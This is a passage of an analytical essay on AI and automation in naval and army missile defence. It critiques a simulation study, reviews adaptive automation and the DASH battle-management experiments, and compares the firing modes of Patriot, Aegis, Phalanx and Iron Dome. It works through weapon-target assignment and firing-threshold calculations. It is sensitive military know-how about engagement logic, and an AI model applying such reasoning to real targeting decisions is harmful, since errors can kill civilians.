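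This also explains the most quotable finding, that defenders can beat the fastest threat only if AI cuts decision time by more than about 97%. The figure is 1 − 1.51/58.65, or 97.4%, which compares the flight times of two threats and contains no information about AI. If the team had picked a slow scenario of 30 minutes, the required saving would have been 95%. They repeated the exercise with differently shaped distributions of decision times but kept the same two end points, so the result was bound to stay at 97%.

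The 83.5% success rate for full automation has a similar origin. Two pairs of decisions run side by side in the model, so the 17 decisions take only as long as 15. People take about 52 of the 59 minutes available, which leaves a comfortable margin. Software takes about 1.35 minutes, but the model adds roughly 0.10 minutes of delay for the network, sensors and launcher, which brings the total to 1.45 of the 1.51 minutes available. Since the missile's flight time varies by up to 10%, it should arrive before the sequence ends in roughly 12% to 18% of runs, depending on rounding. The recorded failure rate was 16.5%. The fixed six-second delay, which hardly matters in the hour-long human sequence, therefore accounts for most of the difference between the perfect human score and the software's score.

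The team also reported that the "observe" phase had the strongest effect on total time, and recommended it as a prime candidate for high automation. That finding was almost inevitable, because the phase contains seven of the 17 decisions, which are all equally long.

The scenario's time limit of 9.72 minutes does not match the study's table of threats, which gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000 km and a speed of 205.8 km per minute. Under the study's rule, the clock starts when the missile comes within the radar's range of 4,828 km, which would allow 23.5 minutes. A time of 9.72 minutes fits a flight of 2,000 km, so the 12,000 is probably a misprint. The discrepancy matters to anyone checking the result, because on the study's curve the risk-based levels need roughly 16 minutes for the full sequence, which is too long for the scenario as run but well within 23.5 minutes.

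Some of the other assumptions favour the defence. Detection and interception always work, and the launcher fires within one second of the order. The team mentions no time for the interceptor to reach its target, but at the speed they list for the Navy's Standard Missile 2, hitting the DF-17 20 km out would take about 22 of the 91 seconds. One assumption works against the defence. A run counted as a success only if the defenders had finished assessing the shot and authorising another before the missile was due to arrive, which is stricter than necessary when the first shot always hits.

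The most serious problem is that the simulation doesn't penalise mistakes. It contains one hostile missile and no airliners, so skipping a careful check for friendly aircraft can only improve the software's results. Risk affects the choice of initial levels but not the calculations that follow. In a model built this way, more automation will look better whenever time is short, whatever the software's error rate. The team warns that the levels needed against some threats may carry more risk than doctrine allows, but a commander can't use their simulation to weigh that need against the risk.

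### The same levels with different timings

The shape of the curve is questionable too. It gives a level 7 decision 0.86 minutes, about ten times as long as a level 10 decision, although at both levels the machine acts without waiting for anyone. Most of the time saved should come in a single jump between levels 5 and 6, where the machine stops waiting for approval, with some time added back at level 6 for a veto. No general curve is likely to be adequate, and a planner would do better to time the crew. Jamieson and Skraaning say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models showed little use in predicting performance.

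The table below shows how much the conclusion depends on the guess. It keeps the risk-based levels and changes only the times. The last two rows use the ten-second approval from the earlier example of a ship under attack, and keep the model's parallel steps and six seconds of delay.

| Time per human decision | Time per software decision | Whole sequence | In time for 9.72 minutes? | In time for 1.51 minutes? |
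|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.45 minutes (the study's curve) | 5 to 52 seconds | About 16 minutes | No | No |
| 10 seconds | 5.3 seconds | About 110 seconds | Yes | No |
| 10 seconds | 1 second | About 66 seconds | Yes | Yes |

If decisions take ten seconds, the levels of automation that failed in every run of the middle scenario succeed with nearly eight minutes to spare. With quick software, they also fit the shortest scenario, though the interceptor's flight would use most of the remaining time. Ten seconds may be too short to check where friendly aircraft are, but nothing in the study shows that the check takes three and a half minutes. The captain of the USS Carney put his crew's whole response to a ballistic missile at 9 to 20 seconds.

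Automation levels chosen for safety can be too slow, so the study's general finding holds in a weaker form even without its timings. Five human decisions at ten seconds each take 50 seconds, but a ship has only about 28 seconds to respond to a supersonic sea-skimming missile. However, the study's suggestion that ten minutes is too short for people to make the riskiest decisions themselves does not hold up.

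The method is also still useful, probably mainly because it shows which decisions take the most time. In the study's middle scenario, the friendly-force check and the choice of attack together take nearly seven of the 9.72 minutes. A planner can try other options before automating either one. Much of the work of knowing where friendly aircraft are can happen before the attack, for instance by keeping them out of a zone, so that the operator only has to confirm that the zone is still clear. The software could also present the priority, the choice of attack and the request to fire as one recommendation, so that the crew waits for one approval instead of three. That would save perhaps twenty seconds, but each part would be checked less carefully.

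### Levels that change with the threat

The study's risk ratings apply to any threat, which is hard to defend because the team itself notes that missiles are easier to identify than slower aircraft. US doctrine already allows engagement authority to vary with the threat. A planner could vary automation in the same way, with one set of levels for ballistic missiles and a more cautious set for aircraft.

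Bonnie Johnson, who advised the 2020 project, moved in this direction in a later study with Green and other colleagues, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*. They divide the chain into 28 functions and say that the acceptable level of automation for each varies with its time, risk and uncertainty, which depend on the situation. Their list includes two functions that the earlier 17 lacked: working out how much time is available and verifying the rules of engagement. Both seem essential, because software can't determine whether there is time to wait for a person without an estimate of the time remaining, and a well-aimed shot at a hostile target can still break the rules. The study then matches AI techniques to the functions, so it doesn't propose a level of automation for either.

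The level of automation can also change during an engagement. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe a combat system that sets the level separately for each task and each track. The operator and the software both assess every track continuously, and the system stores their assessments side by side. At the lowest of the four levels, the operator can look up the software's assessment. At the second, the software warns the operator when the two assessments differ. At the third, it acts and alerts the operator, who can intervene. At the fourth, it takes over the task entirely.

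The software takes over work when the operator is overloaded or misses a deadline. The system estimates overload from the number of tracks, how many of them are unknown, suspect or hostile, how slowly the operator responds, and how far the operator's picture has drifted from the software's. It then takes over the tasks that matter least to the operator's understanding of the battle, and hands them back when the load falls. Deadlines are set by distance from the ship. If nobody has identified a track by the time it reaches a set distance, or nobody has engaged a hostile missile by then, the software steps in for that track alone.

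Deadlines could solve the "safe but too slow" problem. The friendly-force check could stay at level 3 while there is time for it, and move to level 6 or 7 only when waiting longer would mean losing the chance to fire. No one would have to choose a single level for both a crew with ten minutes, which would keep nearly all its authority, and a crew with thirty seconds, which would lose it almost at once.

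It is difficult to know why an operator has not acted. De Greef and Arciszewski mention distraction, tunnel vision and an operator "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences". A deadline treats these cases alike, but the software should step in when the operator has missed a missile and not when the operator is holding fire because the track might be an airliner. The operator would need a way to register a deliberate refusal, such as a hold button that stops the clock for that track, and would have to know that the clock was running.

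Some evidence suggests that the general approach helps. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60% when eight naval officers used adaptive automation in a realistic command setting. This appears to be the trial that de Greef and Arciszewski also describe, in which four warfare officers and four assistants spent much of their time classifying and identifying contacts, in scenarios that included smuggling and a possible terrorist attack. The trial supports shifting classification and identification to software when officers are under pressure, but it is much weaker support for letting software fire when a deadline passes.

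A newer, small study of uncrewed naval boats also favours mixed levels of automation. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, compared two interfaces. In one, software proposes tasks for a person to select, and in the other, it acts on goals the person has set. Two naval experts tried both as a situation grew more urgent, and neither interface was clearly better throughout. The team then built a mixed version that gathers and interprets information on its own, ranks possible actions for a person, and waits for approval before doing anything safety-critical. After two more experts tested it, the team concluded that the right level depends on both the step and the situation. The study involved only four experts and a surveillance task, so it can't settle the question for missile defence, but its conclusion agrees with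 the older Dutch work.

Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators using their design may lose track of which mode they are in and who is in control. Operators may also come to rely on software that handles the early steps well, and then intervene too late in the later ones. A chain with 17 levels, some of them changing by the second, would make both problems worse. Designers therefore have reason to use only a few settings and to lock the most dangerous decisions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during a mission. The TNO design allows such locks.

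The name of a mode can be misleading. In the TNO design, a "human-approved" action goes ahead after a person approves it or after a visible countdown runs out. The countdown puts this mode at level 6 on the ten-level scale, because the system acts if the operator does nothing. A planner who buys a system with this mode to keep the choice of attack with a person could find that the software makes the choice whenever the crew is too busy to respond.

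## AI that advises: identifying threats and pairing them with weapons

Even when a person makes the decision to fire, software can handle most of the tasks leading up to it. It can merge radar reports into tracks, suggest what each track is, rank the threats and propose an interceptor for each one. Each task uses the previous one's output, so an early mistake can lead to a recommendation to fire that looks sound to the officer.

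| Task | Input | Output | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Reports from radars, cameras and satellites | One track per object | Two objects merged into one, one object shown as two, identities swapped when paths cross |
| Classifying a track | Speed, height, route, radar signature, transponder reply | A label, usually with a probability | Airliner labelled hostile, missile labelled harmless, new type forced into a known class |
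| Ranking threats | Labels, predicted time and place of impact, value of defended places | An ordered list | Decoy near the top, wrong guess about where a turning missile is heading |
| Recommending weapons | Ranked list, interceptors left, chances of a hit | A weapon and launch time for each threat | A good plan for the wrong numbers, interceptors spent that a later wave will require |

### From echoes to a ranked list

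Sensor fusion software combines data from several sensors. It first works out which echoes come from the same object by predicting where each track should be and matching it with new echoes close to that point. Then it averages the matched measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor. For example, one radar might measure a missile at 10,000 metres with a typical error of 100 metres, and another at 10,100 metres with a typical error of 50 metres. The usual method weights each measurement by the inverse square of its error, so the second radar counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 10,080 metres, with a typical error of about 45 metres.

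Matching sensor reports to the right objects is harder than averaging them. A radar that points one degree off true will place an object 100 km away about 1.7 km from its real position, and the software may then open a second track for a missile that doesn't exist. Two drones flying close together can also end up sharing one track, so that the crew sends one interceptor at two targets. In September 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for better tracking software and listed closely spaced objects among the things existing tools struggle with (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026).

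The probability that a track labelled hostile really is hostile depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose the software correctly labels 99% of hostile drones and wrongly labels 1% of civilian aircraft as hostile. On a quiet day with 1,000 civilian aircraft and 10 hostile drones, it will label about 20 tracks as hostile, and half of them will be civilian. In a raid with 100 hostile drones and 10 civilian aircraft, it will correctly label about 99 drones, and the chance that it mislabels any civilian aircraft is only about 10%. A crew that has learned to trust the label during raids could therefore fire on a civilian aircraft on a quiet day, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

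A probability is more useful than a bare label because a commander can weigh it against the harm each mistake would do. If a commander judges that an attacker that gets through would do 10 units of harm and that shooting down an airliner would do 1,000, then firing reduces the expected harm only when the track is more than about 99% likely to be hostile (1,000 divided by 1,010). This rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the tracks scored at 99% turn out to be hostile. Calibration is difficult to check for a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet.

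The software can rank threats by multiplying the probability that a track is hostile, the probability that it will hit something, and the value of what it would hit. The values come from the commander's list of defended places. An attacker who understands the ranking can build cheap decoys that fly like the most dangerous missile. An officer who sees only a score of 9 also can't tell whether it is high because the track is very likely to be hostile or because the place it threatens is valuable.

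### Which interceptor for which threat

Operations researchers call the last task the weapon-target assignment problem. Each threat has a value V, the harm it will do if it gets through. Each pairing has a kill probability p, the chance that this interceptor destroys that threat. The software looks for the assignment with the lowest expected loss:

Expected loss = Σ (over threats) V × Π (over interceptors assigned to that threat) (1 − p)

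The product is the chance that every interceptor sent at a threat misses. Multiplying it by V gives the average harm from that threat, and the sum adds up this harm across all threats.

Take two missiles, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, and three interceptors that each have a kill probability of 0.7.

| Sent at the larger threat | Sent at the smaller threat | Loss from the larger | Loss from the smaller | Expected loss |
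|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan is to send two interceptors at the larger missile and one at the smaller. Sending the third at the larger missile would reduce the loss by only 0.63, because the first two will probably have destroyed it already, while sending it at the smaller missile reduces the loss by 2.8.

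When all the interceptors are alike, a simple rule finds the best plan: send each one in turn to wherever it reduces the expected loss most. The rule can fail when they differ. Suppose the crew has a long-range interceptor that hits the larger missile 80% of the time and the smaller one 70% of the time, and a short-range one that hits the larger missile 70% of the time and can't reach the smaller one. The rule sends both interceptors at the larger missile, and the expected loss is 4.6. Sending the long-range interceptor at the smaller missile instead lowers the expected loss to 4.2. With ten threats and twenty interceptors of different kinds, there are 10 to the power of 20 ways to assign them all, which is too many for a crew to compare, and software can usually only find a good plan that may not be the best. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) noted that hypersonic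 missiles and other fast weapons also leave less time for this calculation.

Some errors in the inputs matter much more than others. Sending two interceptors at the larger missile and one at the smaller remains the best plan for any value of the smaller missile between 0.9 and 10, so valuing it at 4 or 6 makes no difference to the plan. But if jamming cuts the kill probability below about 0.37, the best plan is to send all three at the larger missile. The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. If both interceptors sent at the larger missile are following the same bad track, they will probably miss together. In the extreme case, the second interceptor adds nothing and the expected loss is 4.2, twice the calculated figure.

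The formula also ignores later attacks. If a third missile worth 10 is a minute behind the first two, a crew that has used up its interceptors on the two-and-one plan faces an expected loss of 12.1. Firing only one at each of the first two missiles and holding one back for the third would reduce this to 7.2. More elaborate versions of the problem allow for later waves, but somebody has to estimate how many missiles are still to come.

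There is no term for a false engagement either. If the classifier has labelled an airliner as a missile worth 10, the best plan sends two interceptors at it, with a 91% chance of shooting it down. Designers can add a penalty for hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft, weighted by the chance that the track is such an aircraft, but this again relies on the classifier's probabilities.

### What the DASH experiments measured

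Much of the public evidence on advisory tools comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one part of a battle manager's job, and military crews try them in simulated scenarios. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version, called MASH, that combined several tools.

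| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI, or AI alone | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Judge which actions are open | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some plans unworkable; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid, best tool 97% |
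| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 in that time, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write plans | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In DASH 1, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), the tools judged which actions against an object were permissible, possible and desirable. Besides the gain in speed, the Air Force reported three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. But the staff dealt with only twice as many problems, so other work must have taken up much of their time. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because they used the AI on their second run.

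DASH 2 is the closest to air defence, since choosing the best available weapon for a target is much the same problem as the one above. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the series, gave reporters the figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. Claude added that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. An officer in a hurry could easily miss an error like that because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

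The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives a more favourable account. It reports that the software was as accurate as people and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if people also produce many unworkable plans.

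The 400-fold figure leaves out the time it takes to check the plans. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each of the ten plans, checking takes five minutes, and the crew finishes about three times sooner than by hand. The 6,000 solutions come to 300 per problem, which would take 50 minutes to read at ten seconds each. Producing more options than a crew under attack can read has no obvious value unless the software also picks out the best few, and then the quality of its selection matters more than the number of options.

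DASH 3 has the most striking result, and it needs the most caution. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those that people wrote, but gives no scores for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the best tool's developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing papers in a form their software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The human planners had the same 20 or so pages to read, an hour to work and deliberately unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Most of them had trained for air operations. A Patriot crew defending a base against a kind of attack it has rehearsed would probably do far better than 48%.

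The one error that Claude described in detail after DASH 2 was proposing infrared weapons on cloudy days. The simulation for DASH 3 could not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making this error. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan a force can carry out.

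MASH linked tools from different companies so that one identified objects, a second matched capabilities to them and a third wrote the plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund saying the data analysis was still going on. Linking tools makes the accuracy of each one more important. If three tools are each right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right 91% of the time. At 70% each, it is right 34% of the time, unless someone catches the errors between steps.

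In the July 2026 scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, which is a good test for any tool that recommends a shot. Researchers tracked the crew's performance with and without the companies' software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes this design but gives no results for speed or accuracy.

These experiments support using AI to draft plans when a staff has minutes or hours. They are much weaker evidence for using it on a ship with 28 seconds, where eight seconds of computing would take more than a quarter of the available time. Speed needn't be an obstacle, because a program written only for weapon assignment can solve small problems like the one above almost instantly. But none of the published accounts reports how often a crew with AI accepted a bad recommendation, which is the figure an air defence commander would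 most want.

### What the Pentagon is buying

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit issued a call for software that combines radar data, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A ballistic missile travelling at 2 km per second covers 10 km in five seconds. A five-second delay hardly matters for an intercontinental missile with a half-hour flight, but it would take up nearly a fifth of the time available against a supersonic sea-skimmer.

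According to Peck, the software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analyst review, human supervision or automated workflows. Under the call, the software should also connect directly to other machines to drive automated command and control. The same alert could therefore go to an officer's screen in one unit and straight into a firing computer in another. How much of an engagement a force has automated depends on what it connects to the tracking software, so a buyer can't tell from the software alone.

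The US Army wants to automate some of its operators' work so that it needs fewer people. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, described the steps to Defense News in March 2025 (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). The Army would list what each operator does at each terminal, identify the data that prompt each action, write down the rule the operator uses to get from the data to a decision, and then code software to do the same. At certain trigger points, the software would have to hand the decision back to a person because it lacked the authority to make it.

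This order of work is sensible because it requires the Army to write down where the software's authority ends. Writing that rule is probably the difficult part. Operators can describe how they handle a routine track but may struggle to explain why a particular track made them hesitate, and software built from their descriptions will lack whatever they left out.

Lozano wants to extend the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects the Army's radars and launchers on one network. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* gives the system's slogan as "any sensor, best weapon". A network like this gives defenders more ways to stop each missile, but it also enlarges the assignment problem, since a battery that once chose among its own interceptors now has to consider everyone else's. This strengthens the case for software that recommends a pairing.

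By October 2025 Lozano was telling industry that the technology still had to catch up. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that language models could not yet reason spatially or follow a battle in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so that assessment of AI in general is out of date, but this doesn't mean a fire-control version is ready. A year later, according to Seck's *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026), the Army had earmarked an air defence unit to support Golden Dome, but its missile defence commander was still speaking of the time "when the systems are fielded".

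Companies make larger claims. The Army has chosen Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril, to control weapons against small drones in a mobile version of IBCS. Anduril calls it a "next-generation fire control platform" (DefenseScoop, 2025), which is a sales description, not a test result. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to put AI into missile defence, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI. Peck mentions both deals but gives no performance figures. The deals suggest where companies expect the Pentagon to spend money.

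### How advice turns into a decision

An officer who approves a recommendation formally makes the decision, but how much of the officer's own judgement goes into it depends on what the screen shows and how long the officer has to look at it.

Suppose the display in the two-missile example shows only the best plan, which fires two interceptors at the larger missile and one at the smaller. At a kill probability of 0.7, the next-best plan is much worse, with an expected loss of 3.36 against 2.1, so the officer loses little by not seeing it. At 0.4, the best plan has an expected loss of 6.0, and firing all three interceptors at the larger missile is nearly as good, at 6.16. An officer who knows that the larger missile is heading for an occupied barracks might reasonably choose to fire all three at it. A display with one option looks the same whether the next-best plan is much worse or nearly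 equal. Showing that plan and its expected loss would take one more line.

Giving an officer several engagement plans does not help if they all depend on the same mistake. If the software has labelled an airliner as a missile, three plans for shooting it down let the officer choose an interceptor but give no reason to doubt the label. To question the label, the officer needs to see the evidence for it, such as a missing transponder reply or a route outside the approved corridors, and needs enough time to read that evidence.

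In ten seconds, an officer can see that a track is fast and inbound, but cannot check whether two radars have been following the same object or whether the kill probabilities allow for jamming. Refusing a recommendation is also harder than accepting it. Unless the software has another plan ready, refusing means that nobody fires, and the officer will have to answer personally for any threat that gets through. An officer who agrees can at least point to the recommendation. Experiments on over-reliance have found that people can accept automated advice too readily even without this pressure.

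If 97% of the AI's recommendations to fire are sound and the officer approves all of them, 97% of the shots are sound, and each comes ten seconds later than it would without the officer. If the officer stops half of the bad recommendations and none of the good ones, about 98.5% of the shots are sound. That may be well worth the delay when the bad recommendations include firing on airliners, but only if the officer catches them.

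Plans to cut staffing make this less likely. Lozano expects AI-assisted engagement centres to need fewer soldiers, who will spend less time on each task, while keeping a human in the loop "or however you want to look at it". He also recognises that people who have left surveillance to the software will be hard to bring up to speed when they have to make a decision.

Some vendors see human approval as a temporary stage. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons for use against drones, told a conference in September 2026 that airmen need to trust their systems when they have only seconds to respond. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt sees humans starting in the loop and eventually ending up outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the path is plausible. If a crew approves every recommendation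 for a year, its record will contain no case in which the approval step changed the decision. Someone could use that record to argue for removing the step, although it would look the same whether the software had made no serious mistakes or the crew had missed the ones it made.

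## Who or what fires: manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Most air defence systems let a commander choose in advance who or what fires the interceptors. In manual mode, people pick the target and order the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement and waits for approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it.

The names of the modes vary between sources. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, uses "manual" for any mode in which an operator authorises the launch, including the mode the US Army calls semi-automatic. It is safer to distinguish modes by what happens if the crew does nothing than by their names.

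### Four systems in service

Patriot's modes are the best documented, largely because John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) equates semi-automatic mode with management by consent and automatic mode with management by exception, and notes that management by consent is slower but lets people process more information.

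The crew sets identification to automatic or manual separately from engagement. A battery with automatic engagement and manual identification would fire by itself, but presumably only at tracks that a person had labelled.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Patriot works much lower down, where tracks are more numerous and harder to tell apart. Hawley's main complaint is that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode. Crews first used it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles,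 because the semi-automatic mode gave too little help against targets that fast.

Aegis, the US Navy's ship system, gives the crew more control over what the automatic mode does. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship combat system manuals, describes a function that lets people enter "doctrine" by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. Doctrine here means computer settings, not the usual published guidance. The specification covers ship systems in general, but Aegis crews also use this kind of doctrine. An invented example is "engage any track that is faster than 600 metres per second, inbound and within 40 km".

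In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the automatic setting on Aegis "full auto-special". He says that a person turns on such modes, supervises them and can turn them off. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, puts Aegis and Patriot in the same class of human-supervised weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He adds that both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

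The Phalanx gun can fire without human permission once it is in automatic mode. Lord Astor of Hever seemed to contradict this in 2014, when he answered a parliamentary question for the Ministry of Defence. He said that Phalanx was an exception to the practice of having people find the targets, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". British military doctrine, which Bode and Watts also quote, says that the gun can destroy incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". Both statements can be true if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising release. A promise that a human authorises every release is therefore not very informative unless it specifies whether the person approves each burst of fire separately or approves all firing over several hours at once.

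Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land. Its commanders decide which areas to protect, and the battery can let rockets fall on open ground. Two accounts of the firing decision leave it unclear whether the crew must accept the computer's plan before the battery fires (management by consent) or the battery fires unless they override it (management by exception). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that Iron Dome and Phalanx offer "an opportunity for a human override". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that people working with such systems have a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, if they have any role at all.

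| System and mode | What people set beforehand | What the machine then decides | If the crew does nothing | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Engagement mode, identification mode | Which engagement to propose | No shot | Withhold approval, or abort in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | The same, and whether the mode covers only ballistic missiles | Whether and when to fire | Shot | Halt the engagement, put the launchers on standby, or abort in flight |
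| Aegis, auto-special | Rules entered as "doctrine" | Which tracks meet the rules, and when to fire | Shot | Override the engagement or turn the mode off |
| Phalanx, automatic | The mode and its firing limits | Which track to shoot, and when | Shot | Veto within seconds or turn the mode off |
| Iron Dome | Areas to protect | Which rockets to intercept, and how | Accounts differ | Reject or override the plan within seconds |

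The table shows what the systems can do, which may differ from how crews use them. Bode and Watts warn that public information on automatic functions is often vague. They also warn that rules of engagement, which are mostly secret and change with the situation, may forbid a crew from using a mode that the system has.

They also argue that the difference between approving and vetoing can disappear in practice, because an operator working at the machine's speed only has time to object. They report that several close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detection to engagement. An operator who needs ten seconds to look at a track would be too late to stop the shot. The two modes still differ when a crew freezes or is looking elsewhere, because a system that needs approval will hold its fire, while one that only allows a veto will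 fire.

### Limits on automatic fire

Conditional automation falls between having a commander approve every shot and letting the machine fire at anything. The machine may fire by itself only at tracks that meet every limit set in advance, and the crew must approve firing at any other track. Strict limits therefore don't let threats through by themselves, but they give the crew more tracks to review.

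**Area.** A commander can confine automatic fire to a zone around the defended place and draw its edges to avoid an airline route. A person usually still has time to examine tracks outside the zone. But a small zone may leave the system too little time to react. In the earlier ship example, if the system starts its 8-second reaction only when the missile enters the zone, the zone has to extend about 5 km from the ship for a subsonic missile and nearly 11 km for a supersonic one. Near a busy airport, it may be impossible to keep airliners out of a zone that size.

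The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to Work, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search area or mission length grew. A larger zone likewise exposes an air defence battery to more harmless traffic, although the battery doesn't roam.

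**Target type.** Limits on target type come closest to what a commander cares about. US autonomous weapons compare each potential target with a library of approved ones and do not attack without a match. Patriot can restrict its automatic mode to ballistic missiles, which should protect aircraft as long as the software classifies targets correctly. In 2003 a battery in this mode fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18. A library can also be too narrow to match a new missile.

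**Speed.** Radar measures speed fairly directly, so a minimum speed can be applied without identifying the target. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres per second, and a minimum of 600 would exclude every airliner in service. It would also exclude the subsonic missile in the example, at 290 metres per second, and a Shahed drone, at 50. A minimum of 270 would include the missile, but it could also include an airliner with a strong tailwind, whose ground speed can exceed 300 metres per second. A minimum speed is therefore very useful against ballistic and supersonic missiles but almost useless against the slower weapons that often arrive in the largest numbers.

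**Heading.** Requiring a track to head within 5 degrees of the ship would exclude most passing aircraft, because most harmless traffic is going somewhere else. A track that meets this limit at 20 km will pass within about 1.7 km of the ship unless it turns. The limit works badly at an air base that shares its runway with an airline, because arriving airliners fly straight towards the defended place. It also excludes a missile approaching on a dog-leg until its last turn, when little time remains.

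A time limit can end permission to fire automatically after, say, half an hour. Suppose harmless tracks that meet every other limit appear at random about once every 1,000 hours. A battery left in automatic mode for a month would have about a 51% chance of firing at one of them. If the crew used the mode for only half an hour a day, the chance over the same month would fall to about 1.5%. The main danger of a time limit is that permission runs out in the middle of an attack. A warning a few minutes before expiry would help, but a crew that gets one every half hour may start renewing permission without thinking.

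Combining limits adds protection, but less than it seems to, because speed, heading, position and target type all come from the same track. A false track can pass all four tests, and a fifth test based on the same data may add very little. The time limit still helps when the track is false, because it reduces the hours in which such a track can trigger a shot.

### How sure the machine has to be

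Even a track that meets every limit may not be hostile. In the earlier airliner example, firing made sense only if the probability that the track was hostile was above about 99%. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to fire on a track that isn't hostile, compared with failing to fire on one that is.

Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, L the harm done by a leaker and F the harm done by a false engagement. Holding fire costs p × L on average. Firing costs (1 − p) × F, assuming for now that the interceptor hits whatever is there. Firing is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × L, which is the same as:

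p > F / (F + L)

If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a leaker, the threshold for firing is a 10/11 (about 91%) probability that the track is hostile. At 90%, the crew or the software should hold fire. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

| Harm of a false engagement compared with a leaker | Firing justified above | A case where a commander might judge it so |
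|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% | Launching a decoy instead of an interceptor |
| One tenth | 9% | A track like a ballistic missile, heading for a city, with no aircraft nearby |
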